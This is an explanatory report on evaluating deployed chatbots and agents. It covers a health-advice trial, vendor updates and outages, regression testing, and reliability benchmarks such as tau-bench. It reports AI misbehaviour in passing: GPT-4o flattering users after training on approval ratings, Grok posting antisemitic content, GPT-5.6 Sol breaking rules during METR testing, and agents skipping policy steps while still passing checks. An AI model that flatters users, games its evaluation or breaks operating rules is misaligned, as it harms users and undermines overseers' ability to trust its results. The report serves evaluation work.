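The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, according to *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* in The New Indian Express. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the results:

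| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

In the Oxford trial, the models alone outperformed participants using them by about 60 percentage points at identifying conditions, but by only about 12 at choosing an action. The models were poor at choosing an action even when they had all the facts, so perfect communication could have improved participants' choices only modestly unless participants had also corrected the models' mistakes. For conditions, nearly all of the loss occurred in communication between the model and the participant.

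### Why people did worse than the models

A test of the model alone gives the model $f$ the written scenario $s$ and scores its reply, $f(s)$. In the trial, a participant read the scenario and typed a message $u(s)$. The model replied to that message, and the participant then drew a conclusion from the reply, which we can write as $h$. The trial therefore scored

$$h\big(f(u(s))\big)$$

Both $u$ and $h$ depend on the user, so they differ from person to person. In a longer conversation, each new message also depends on the model's last reply.

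Many of the mistakes came from $u$. One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, the participant had left out details of the pain's location, severity and frequency that would probably have pointed to gallstones. The researchers traced about half of the mistakes to such missing information. That figure probably comes from the 30 or so conversations they studied in detail, which would make it a rough estimate.

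Small differences in wording may matter as well. Two participants had the same scenario, a brain haemorrhage. One described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other described a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. This pair doesn't prove that the wording made the difference, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message. Either way, one run per scenario isn't enough to validate the chatbot.

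The function $h$ failed too. Replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some misunderstood the advice or ignored it.

Bean asks whether the model should be partly responsible for asking the right questions, rather than leaving it to users to write better messages. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. A chatbot that asked where the pain was might have identified gallstones after the same first message, so the information users leave out depends partly on the model.

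### Could tests without people have predicted this?

Bean and colleagues compared their results with standard tests of language models, and models that did well on those tests did badly when people used them. Question-and-answer benchmarks put the relevant facts in the question. Simulated patients, played by another language model, hold a conversation, but The New Indian Express reports that real participants often left out relevant information that simulated patients usually provide. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, sees this mismatch as a failure of construct validity, meaning that the tests did not measure what people took them to measure.

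HealthBench comes closer, since its rubrics can reward a reply that asks for missing information. But the conversation ends before anyone answers the question, so the test can't show whether asking it would have led to better advice. Researchers also can't replay an old conversation with a new model, because the user wrote the later messages in response to the old model.

Better simulations might help. Munns and Meyer (2026), in *SIM-UT*, tested health chatbots used on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya with more than 5,000 simulated turns of conversation in several languages. They based the simulated users on real ones, made some of them adversarial, and recommend the method as standard practice for chatbots that judge how urgently people need care. Simulation is an inexpensive way to find failures before real users do. But estimating how often those failures occur in real use requires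 comparing the simulated users with real ones, because the Oxford result is a reason not to assume that they match.

The trial is limited by its use of written scenarios. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone in pain knows where it hurts without having to read it, but may also be frightened or in a hurry.

The models were also old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI replied that it had phased out its model used in the trial, and that its current models were much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Those figures come from OpenAI's own data, but they address the right problem, and the best recent models would probably do better. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese test, context awareness scores ranged from 0.21 for a small model to 0.67 for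 GPT-6.1-Sol.

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and real people, although the Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages. Later work has mostly gone back to written cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used messages written by Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a partial replication of a different study, used scenarios that models had written under a physician's direction. Its main claim is that the format of a test affects how often newer models seem to fail, which is another reason to run a trial with people.

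### Can experts or later events supply the label?

Medicine has long had to deal with uncertain labels. Expert panels, agreed reference standards and later outcomes supply labels for fixed models, and they could do the same for chatbots. In the Oxford trial, for example, doctors decided in advance which action was right for each scenario.

This works well when the task has a narrow answer, such as naming a condition or choosing one of four levels of urgency. Software can also check some of an agent's work. *InclusionMed* describes PhysicianBench, which gives agents 100 tasks in a simulated health record system. Programs check whether the agent left the record in the right state, and a rubric covers its reasoning and documentation.

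Open-ended advice takes more work to label. A hospital that knows which patients had sepsis can test any number of models against those labels. A judgement about a written reply applies only to that reply, so every new model needs new judgements. A physician who spent one minute on each of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would need about 809 hours, or twenty 40-hour weeks, to grade one model once. OpenAI therefore uses a model as the grader and has physicians check a sample.

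Experts often disagree about ordinary medical labels too, so disagreement among them is a weaker objection than it looks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists interpreting breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, but only 48% for borderline cases. In field trials of psychiatric diagnoses, agreement on major depression was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 75.6% agreement in Hisada and colleagues' study is broadly in line with these figures. Researchers still validate models against such labels, although the noise limits how good any model can appear.

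Checking a chatbot's advice against what later happened to the user avoids the need for a panel. If a user had gallstones, a scan may show them within weeks. But people are less likely to have a scan if the chatbot told them to stay at home, so the records would be most incomplete where the advice was most likely to be dangerous. Trials in working clinics reduce this problem because staff can follow up every patient. The advice can also change the outcome, as a sepsis alert can. And it is hard to tell from an outcome whether an explanation was clear or a warning was missing.

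Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders disagreed on HealthBench conversations that physicians had tagged in advance by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the message was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The type of uncertainty accounts for only about 3% of the total variation, so most disagreement remains unexplained. Test writers could get more reliable labels by filling in the missing details, but real users leave those details out, so the test would become less like real use.

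The Oxford researchers partly avoided this trade-off by having doctors label the full scenario while the chatbot saw only what the participant typed. This gives a firm label for the participant's final decision, but not for the chatbot's first reply. When someone writes only that their stomach hurts, the best reply is probably a question, and doctors would still need a rubric to judge which question to ask.

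## ChatGPT and Grok: behaviour changed by vendor updates and prompts

OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial by saying it had already phased out the model the participants used. Any test of a system that runs on a vendor's servers can go out of date this way, sometimes without the testers knowing. Hospitals using the Epic Sepsis Model, by contrast, could see which version they had.

The reply a user gets depends on the model's weights $w$, the serving system $s$ (the hardware and software that run the weights) and the configuration $c$, so we write the whole system as $f_{w,s,c}$. Changing any of the three makes a new function, and an earlier validation may no longer apply, even if the product keeps its name.

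### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the vendor promises not to change. They gave both snapshots 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked the model to think step by step about whether each was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing. The June snapshot had stopped writing out its steps, so the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same months.

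Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected to the common reading of this study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued that it showed changed behaviour, not lost capability, because a model can have an ability and not display it in response to a particular prompt. They also pointed out that the first version of the study had used only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime and the June model called almost all of them composite, so neither was really checking for divisors.

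Chen and colleagues' revised version includes 500 composites and still shows the drop. The two tests used different composites, which could explain the apparent contradiction. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84% on their test, which is what GPT-4 scored in March. GPT-4 may not have used that shortcut, and Chen and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning in eight replies they inspected. But the score can't establish that the March model was good at recognising primes.

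The objection about capability therefore holds up well. But as Narayanan and Kapoor say, a change in behaviour can still break software built on the model, even if the capability remains. In a test of 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had added formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March, so the model had become better at programming.

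The same update helped a simple agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, raising its share of exactly correct answers from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example from March, GPT-4 had found the right answer but written it in a format that the agent's software couldn't read. The update could therefore have broken one customer's product while fixing another's. *ChatLog* (2023), which tested ChatGPT monthly, also found no steady trend. ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions in text was 24.9% in June, 28.9% in July and 25.1% in September.

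### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

By April 2025 OpenAI had a long list of checks for new versions of ChatGPT. It still released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually informative about how this happened.

OpenAI ran the new version on stored test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release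 test for sycophancy, and it decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many people.

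OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, did harm in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably encouraged flattery because people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it also relied on users' approval. Including more users would have made the test more precise without correcting this problem.

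OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let testers' judgements block a release even when quantitative results are good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Without an announcement, a company that had tested "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" a month earlier would have had little reason to test it again.

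### Claude on faulty servers

A vendor can also change a model's output without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September of that year.

On 5 August Anthropic's software began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents, and the replies got worse. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code.

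The last fault was in the step that chooses the next word. A model assigns a probability to each possible word and picks one at random from the likely ones. Anthropic's servers used a shortcut to find the likeliest words, and the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

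Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first, but these checks didn't detect the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so scores barely changed. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations for privacy reasons. Anthropic investigated after users complained, and began fixing the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared.

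Small error rates matter more for agents, because an agent sends many requests for one task. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, a task that needs 50 requests has a one in three chance of including at least one bad reply:

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{50} \approx 0.33$$

Anthropic's faults were not independent, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server tended to have later requests sent there too. Bad replies were therefore concentrated in fewer conversations and did more damage in each. Still, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the affected period had at least one misrouted message.

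The same model also behaved differently depending on the platform customers used. Neither the stray characters nor the word-choice fault affected Claude on Amazon's or Google's platforms, so a test there would not have revealed either fault in the model that Anthropic's direct customers were using.

### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic comments. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update made the night before, which the company said had accidentally restored old instructions to Grok for 16 hours. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes xAI as saying that the update was "independent of the underlying language model".

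To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed, and identified three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other instructions and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

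This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, which is hard to explain as an echo of other people's posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Outsiders can't separate the effects of two changes made so close together, and xAI didn't say how often the offensive replies appeared with and without each line. Both changes were to the prompt, though, so under either explanation a few sentences of ordinary English could change Grok's behaviour as much as people would normally expect only from a different model.

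### How much prompt wording matters

Chen and colleagues made a more controlled measurement. They asked both snapshots the same questions, with and without the instruction to think step by step. In addition to the prime number task, they asked the model to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

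| Model and task | March, without the instruction | March, with it | June, without it | June, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, primes | 50.5% | 49.6% | 60.4% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 32.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

In March the instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 points on one task and 57 on the other. By June it made almost no difference to GPT-4, but it now helped GPT-3.5. A developer who chose the best prompt in March would have had to choose again in June. Testing a new prompt on an old model, or an old prompt on a new model, is therefore weak evidence of how the new prompt will perform on the new model.

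Instructions can also interfere with one another. When the researchers gave GPT-4 one instruction at a time, either to add a comma to each word or to remove quotation marks, its success rate changed by no more than 4 points between March and June. When they gave both instructions together, it fell by 24 points. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025 with training changes that looked fine individually but caused trouble when combined.

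These models are more than three years old, and newer ones often reason at length without being told to, so there is no reason to expect effects of the same size today. But the 2026 study of test format and triage suggests that the problem persists. In a talk a few months after their article, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that evaluators have to work out whether a result measures something about the model or only about the prompt.

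### Snapshots and their retirement

The simplest protection against changed weights is to request a dated snapshot. A developer who requests "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" gets that version, whereas "gpt-5-mini" is an alias that OpenAI can point to a different one. ChatGPT users can't request a snapshot. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026 but kept it available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found that studies of AI-written radiology reports were inconsistent in reporting which model version they tested.

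A snapshot fixes the weights but not the servers, so pinning Claude Sonnet 4 would not have protected anyone from the routing fault. Snapshots also expire. In 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, and the current terms are somewhat better:

- OpenAI will shut down its GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. It recommends GPT-5.5 as the replacement.
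- OpenAI gave six months' notice for a group of audio models in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. A third-party guide, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, puts the minimum at three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews.
- Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and requests fail after the retirement date. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months. For several current models, Anthropic also gives dates in 2027 before which it doesn't expect to retire them.

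In sixty days, the small hospital in the sepsis example would see about 15 cases, far fewer than it needs to validate a replacement. It could use old cases to test an agent that only reads records, but not one that talks to patients or acts on what it finds.

Software that depends on a model may stop working after the model's retirement date. Make, a company that automates office tasks, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Other hosts switch customers to a newer model automatically. Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before retirement, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. For a hospital or a bank, the failure may be safer, because staff will notice an error message sooner than a switch to an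 untested model.

### Open weights held locally

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads a copy can run it for as long as they like, and no vendor can update or retire it. Such a copy comes closest to the fixed function that external validation assumes, and a hospital that runs one can keep its patients' data on its own computers. Open models may perform worse than proprietary ones. Yi and colleagues cite a study in which open models reached 85–95% of GPT-4's performance at finding errors in radiology reports. Whether that is enough depends on the task, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

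Renting an open model from a cloud company doesn't give the same protection. DigitalOcean, for instance, gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model it hosts. Its customers can move to another host or download the weights, but they would have to check the new serving system.

An organisation that runs its own copy also takes over the work that Anthropic got wrong. An update to a compiler or graphics card driver could change the output, and a hospital probably has fewer engineers than Anthropic to notice. The hospital would need to keep those versions fixed as well, and decide what to do when one of them has a security flaw. A frozen model also lacks information about drugs approved after its training, unless someone supplies it.

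### Regression tests and gradual rollout

A deployer can't prevent every change, so it also needs a way to detect harmful ones. A regression test checks that something which used to work still does. For an agent, the procedure would look something like this:

1. The deployer saves the prompt, tool descriptions, sampling settings and snapshot name together under one version number, and logs that number with every reply.
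2. It collects a fixed set of cases, including ordinary requests, past failures and situations where a mistake would be costly, and decides what counts as a pass for each.
3. It runs every case several times on the current version to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Whenever anything changes, it runs the same cases on the new version and compares the results case by case.
5. If the results are acceptable, it sends a small share of real requests to the new version and increases the share gradually.
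6. It keeps the old version ready, and switches back if failures exceed a limit set in advance.

Versioned prompts make it possible to trace and undo a change. But the saved prompt may not be the one the model receives, as happened at xAI when separate software reintroduced old instructions. Deployers should therefore log the full text sent to the model on each request, although they usually can't log instructions that the vendor adds on its own side.

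The comparison in step 4 has to be case by case because averages hide changes that cancel out. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in March 2023 to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Let $b$ be the percentage of questions it answered correctly in March and wrongly in June, and $r$ the percentage that went the other way. Then

$$b - r = 4.2 \quad\text{and}\quad b + r \le 12.2$$

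so $b$ lies between 4.2 and 8.2. The update may have introduced nearly twice as many new mistakes as the fall in accuracy suggests. Some of these would be chance, which is why step 3 matters. When Chen and colleagues ran an opinion survey twice on the same GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June one.

A clean result also does not rule out rare failures. If a system passes all 300 cases in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$), and that limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Anthropic's routing fault would at first have affected only two or three requests in a set of 300.

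The biggest weakness of a regression set is that it contains only failures somebody thought of. OpenAI had no cases for sycophancy, so running its existing ones more often would not have helped. A set also becomes less informative if developers keep rewriting the prompt until every case passes, but they can hold some cases back for a final check. If a language model grades the answers, the deployer needs to pin its snapshot as well, because a stricter grader would make an unchanged agent look worse. When the vendor eventually retires that snapshot, the deployer will have to regrade the old answers with the new grader to keep the scores comparable.

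Gradual rollout can catch problems that no stored case covers, but only if someone measures the relevant behaviour, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B test. Slow harms, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, may not appear during a short trial. Rollback restores the system but doesn't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or cancelling a booking, so someone has to correct those separately. Rollback is also impossible once the vendor has retired the old snapshot.

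### Is this ordinary software change management?

Most of this is familiar to software engineers. Companies have long relied on databases, browsers and cloud services that other firms update, and they manage the changes with version numbers, tests and staged releases. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o affair to a good report on a service outage. Willison (2023) had earlier criticised the lack of release notes for ChatGPT, a common complaint about software suppliers.

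The Grok and Claude incidents mostly support this view. Accidentally restoring old instructions and sending requests to the wrong server are engineering failures that ordinary engineering can reduce. xAI had a warning in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations and the company blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to CNBC Africa. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that an employee had got round the company's code review, and that xAI promised extra checks and constant monitoring. The July incident came less than two months later. This is evidence that xAI managed changes poorly, but it gives no reason to think that good change management would fail.

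GPT-4o is a harder case because OpenAI followed a fairly careful process and still released the update. Ordinary software also passes its tests with bugs in it, but an engineer can usually read a change to a program, work out which functions it could affect, and concentrate the testing there. Nobody can yet do this reliably with new weights. The 2023 update to GPT-4 changed its results on arithmetic, code formatting, opinion surveys and a Wikipedia agent, improving some and worsening others. A deployer therefore has to treat new weights as a new model and repeat the tests it used to approve the system, while a small correction to a prompt may need only the regression set and a short trial. Regulators also have to decide how much retesting a change requires. The FDA lets medical device makers agree some changes with it in advance, and US bank examiners look at how banks handle changes by their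 vendors.

Change management also has to start from a version that has been shown to be good enough, because a regression test compares the new system with the old one. If the old chatbot gave bad advice to people who described their symptoms poorly, as the chatbots in the Oxford trial did, a new version could pass every regression test and still give the same bad advice.

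## Tau-bench and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol: agents that act in many steps

A regression test for a chatbot can store a user's message and check the reply. But an agent that handles refunds might look up an order, ask the customer a question, wait for the answer and then pay out, with each step depending on the earlier ones. Tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, therefore simulates both the customer and the company's records. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could not settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model broke the rules so often during testing.

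### How tau-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the benchmark at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task combines four things:

- a database of customers and their orders or reservations, which the agent can read and change only through a fixed set of tools
- a written policy, which says, for example, that a customer can exchange items from an order only once
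- a simulated customer, played by a language model with private instructions about who it is and what it wants
- an answer key, which lists the correct changes to the database and any facts the agent must tell the customer

In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, and if its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

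The agent can reach that result by any route. A program compares the final database with the correct one, so an open-ended conversation gets a fixed label without a rubric or a model grader. Each customer's instructions need careful writing because they must allow only one outcome under the policy. The researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities.

The label also misses some mistakes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by returning an item without first asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

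### The chance that every run succeeds

The simulated customer words things differently each time, so an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that $k$ separate runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If $p_t$ is the agent's chance of passing task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

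With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary success rate. Programmers often use a less strict measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. That makes sense if they can try several programs and keep one that works. Pass@k is less suitable for an agent that changes customers' bookings, because a customer whose flight is wrongly cancelled can't choose a better run.

To estimate pass^k, evaluators run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. A task with four successes in five runs contributes 1/5 to pass^4, because only one of the five possible sets of four runs leaves out the failed run.

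Here are three invented agents with the same average:

| Agent | Chance of passing each task | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every task | 80% | 41% |
| B | 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 56% |
| C | 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

Pass^4 is $0.8^4 = 0.41$ for agent A and $(1 + 0.6^4)/2 = 0.56$ for agent B. If the tasks are equally common, each agent fails one customer in five, because a customer gets only one run. But the company can do more about C's failures, which all fall on the same tasks. It can find those tasks by testing and give them to staff. Agent A could fail on any request, and one successful test of a task is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

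GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models tested in 2024, passed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. If every shop task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, since $0.612^8 \approx 0.02$. So GPT-4o must have passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others often, which puts it somewhere between agents A and C.

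The scores also depended on the configuration. Removing the policy from GPT-4o's system prompt lowered its airline score by 22 points but its shop score by only 4, probably because the shop's rules are closer to common sense.

### Scores since 2024

Newer models have largely mastered the early tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecoms company whose customers also have to do things themselves, such as change a setting on their phone. Agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything alone. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects published scores, has since listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

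In March 2026 Sierra added a harder setting, a bank whose policies and procedures fill 698 documents. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and up to 33. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. It was also better at repeating its successes, since its pass^4 was 55% of its pass^1, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2.

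By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so part of the gain over Sierra's figures may come from differences in set-up.

An early error can make the rest of a run fail. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes a version of the benchmark in which customers telephone the agent. Text agents that reason before they answer pass about 85% of tasks, while voice agents pass 26–38% on noisy calls with interruptions. The main bottleneck is checking the caller's identity, because an agent that mishears a name or an email address can't continue the task.

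### Other kinds of reliability

An agent can also be unreliable in ways that pass^k doesn't measure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it keeps working despite small disturbances, whether it can predict its own failures, and how bad those failures are.

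They turned these into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 26 airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that search the web and work with files. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

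Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of $(2p_t - 1)^2$. It is 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. Agent A in the table above would score 0.36, agent B 0.52 and agent C 1. They deliberately left accuracy out of the measure. On Princeton University's dashboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent is 80.8% accurate with an outcome consistency of 0.65, while another is 32.1% accurate but scores 0.69.

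Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

The newer models' stated confidence was better calibrated, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the latest models it was worse. A company that used an agent's confidence to decide which cases staff should check would therefore still miss many failures on tasks like GAIA's.

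Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Reliability can't stay far below accuracy as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent that passes 99% of tasks must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, so inconsistency occurs mainly on tasks that are still hard for agents.

Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of eye-clinic data. In two of its three working modes, Claude made the same mistake with a cut-off in all six runs in which it wrote its own analysis plan, leaving out 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the analysis. Taking the majority answer from several runs would not have caught this.

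### Why old logs can't test a new agent

Researchers can test any new sepsis score on old hospital records, but an old agent's logs depend partly on what that agent did. Suppose the old agent replied to a complaint by asking for the order number, and a new agent would offer a refund. The log doesn't show how the customer would have responded to the offer.

We can write this out. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen and done before step $t$, let $a_t$ be its next action, and let $o_t$ be what comes back, such as a database record or the customer's reply. An agent $\pi$ chooses action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Once the customer has sent the first message, the probability of a whole trajectory is

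$$P_\pi = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $T$ is now the number of steps. A new agent changes the first factor at every step, and $h_t$ changes with it.

With fixed models, evaluators can sometimes reweight old records to resemble a new population. The same idea works for agents in principle. The customers and databases respond to a given action in the same way whichever agent takes it, so those terms cancel, and each old log gets the weight

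$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The weighted average of the old results is then a fair estimate of the new agent's success rate, if the evaluator knows the probabilities and the old agent had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Weighting the old results gives no information about actions the old agent never took.

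Even when both conditions hold, multiplying so many ratios makes the estimate unstable. Imagine that at each step an agent either asks a question or acts, and that the old agent asked half the time while the new one asks 80% of the time. Each ratio is either 1.6 or 0.4. After ten steps the weights range from about 0.0001 to 110, so a few logs dominate the average. The number of equally weighted logs that would be as informative is roughly $n/1.36^T$, where 1.36 is the average squared ratio. For 10,000 logs:

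| Steps in each run | Equivalent number of logs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,353 |
| 10 | 462 |
| 33 | fewer than 1 |

Ten steps is about the average number of tool calls in Sierra's banking tasks, and the maximum is 33. Real agents choose among far more than two messages, so the problem would usually be worse. An evaluator can make the estimate more stable by adding a model of how customers respond, but the result then depends on that model.

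An evaluator can still use old logs by showing the new agent the start of a recorded run and checking whether its next action is sensible. This can reveal bad decisions in situations the old agent got into, but not in situations that only the new agent would create. Real requests from the logs also make good starting points for simulated tasks.

### Where silent mode stops

Suppose an airline runs an agent in silent mode, as a hospital can with a risk score, while its staff deal with the customers. Someone asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, although the customer may cancel it and book another. The agent's run would go like this:

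1. It looks up the reservation. This only reads data, so the airline can let it happen.
2. It writes a message explaining the rule and offering to cancel and rebook. The airline records the message but doesn't send it.
3. It waits for an answer. The customer never saw the offer, so there isn't one.
4. If the customer had agreed, it would have cancelled the ticket and booked a new flight.

The test effectively ends at step 2, but the expensive mistakes, such as cancelling the ticket before checking that the new flight has a free seat, could happen only at step 4. The airline could give the agent the customer's reply to the human member of staff, but that reply answers a different message, or it could make up a reply, in which case it is running a simulation.

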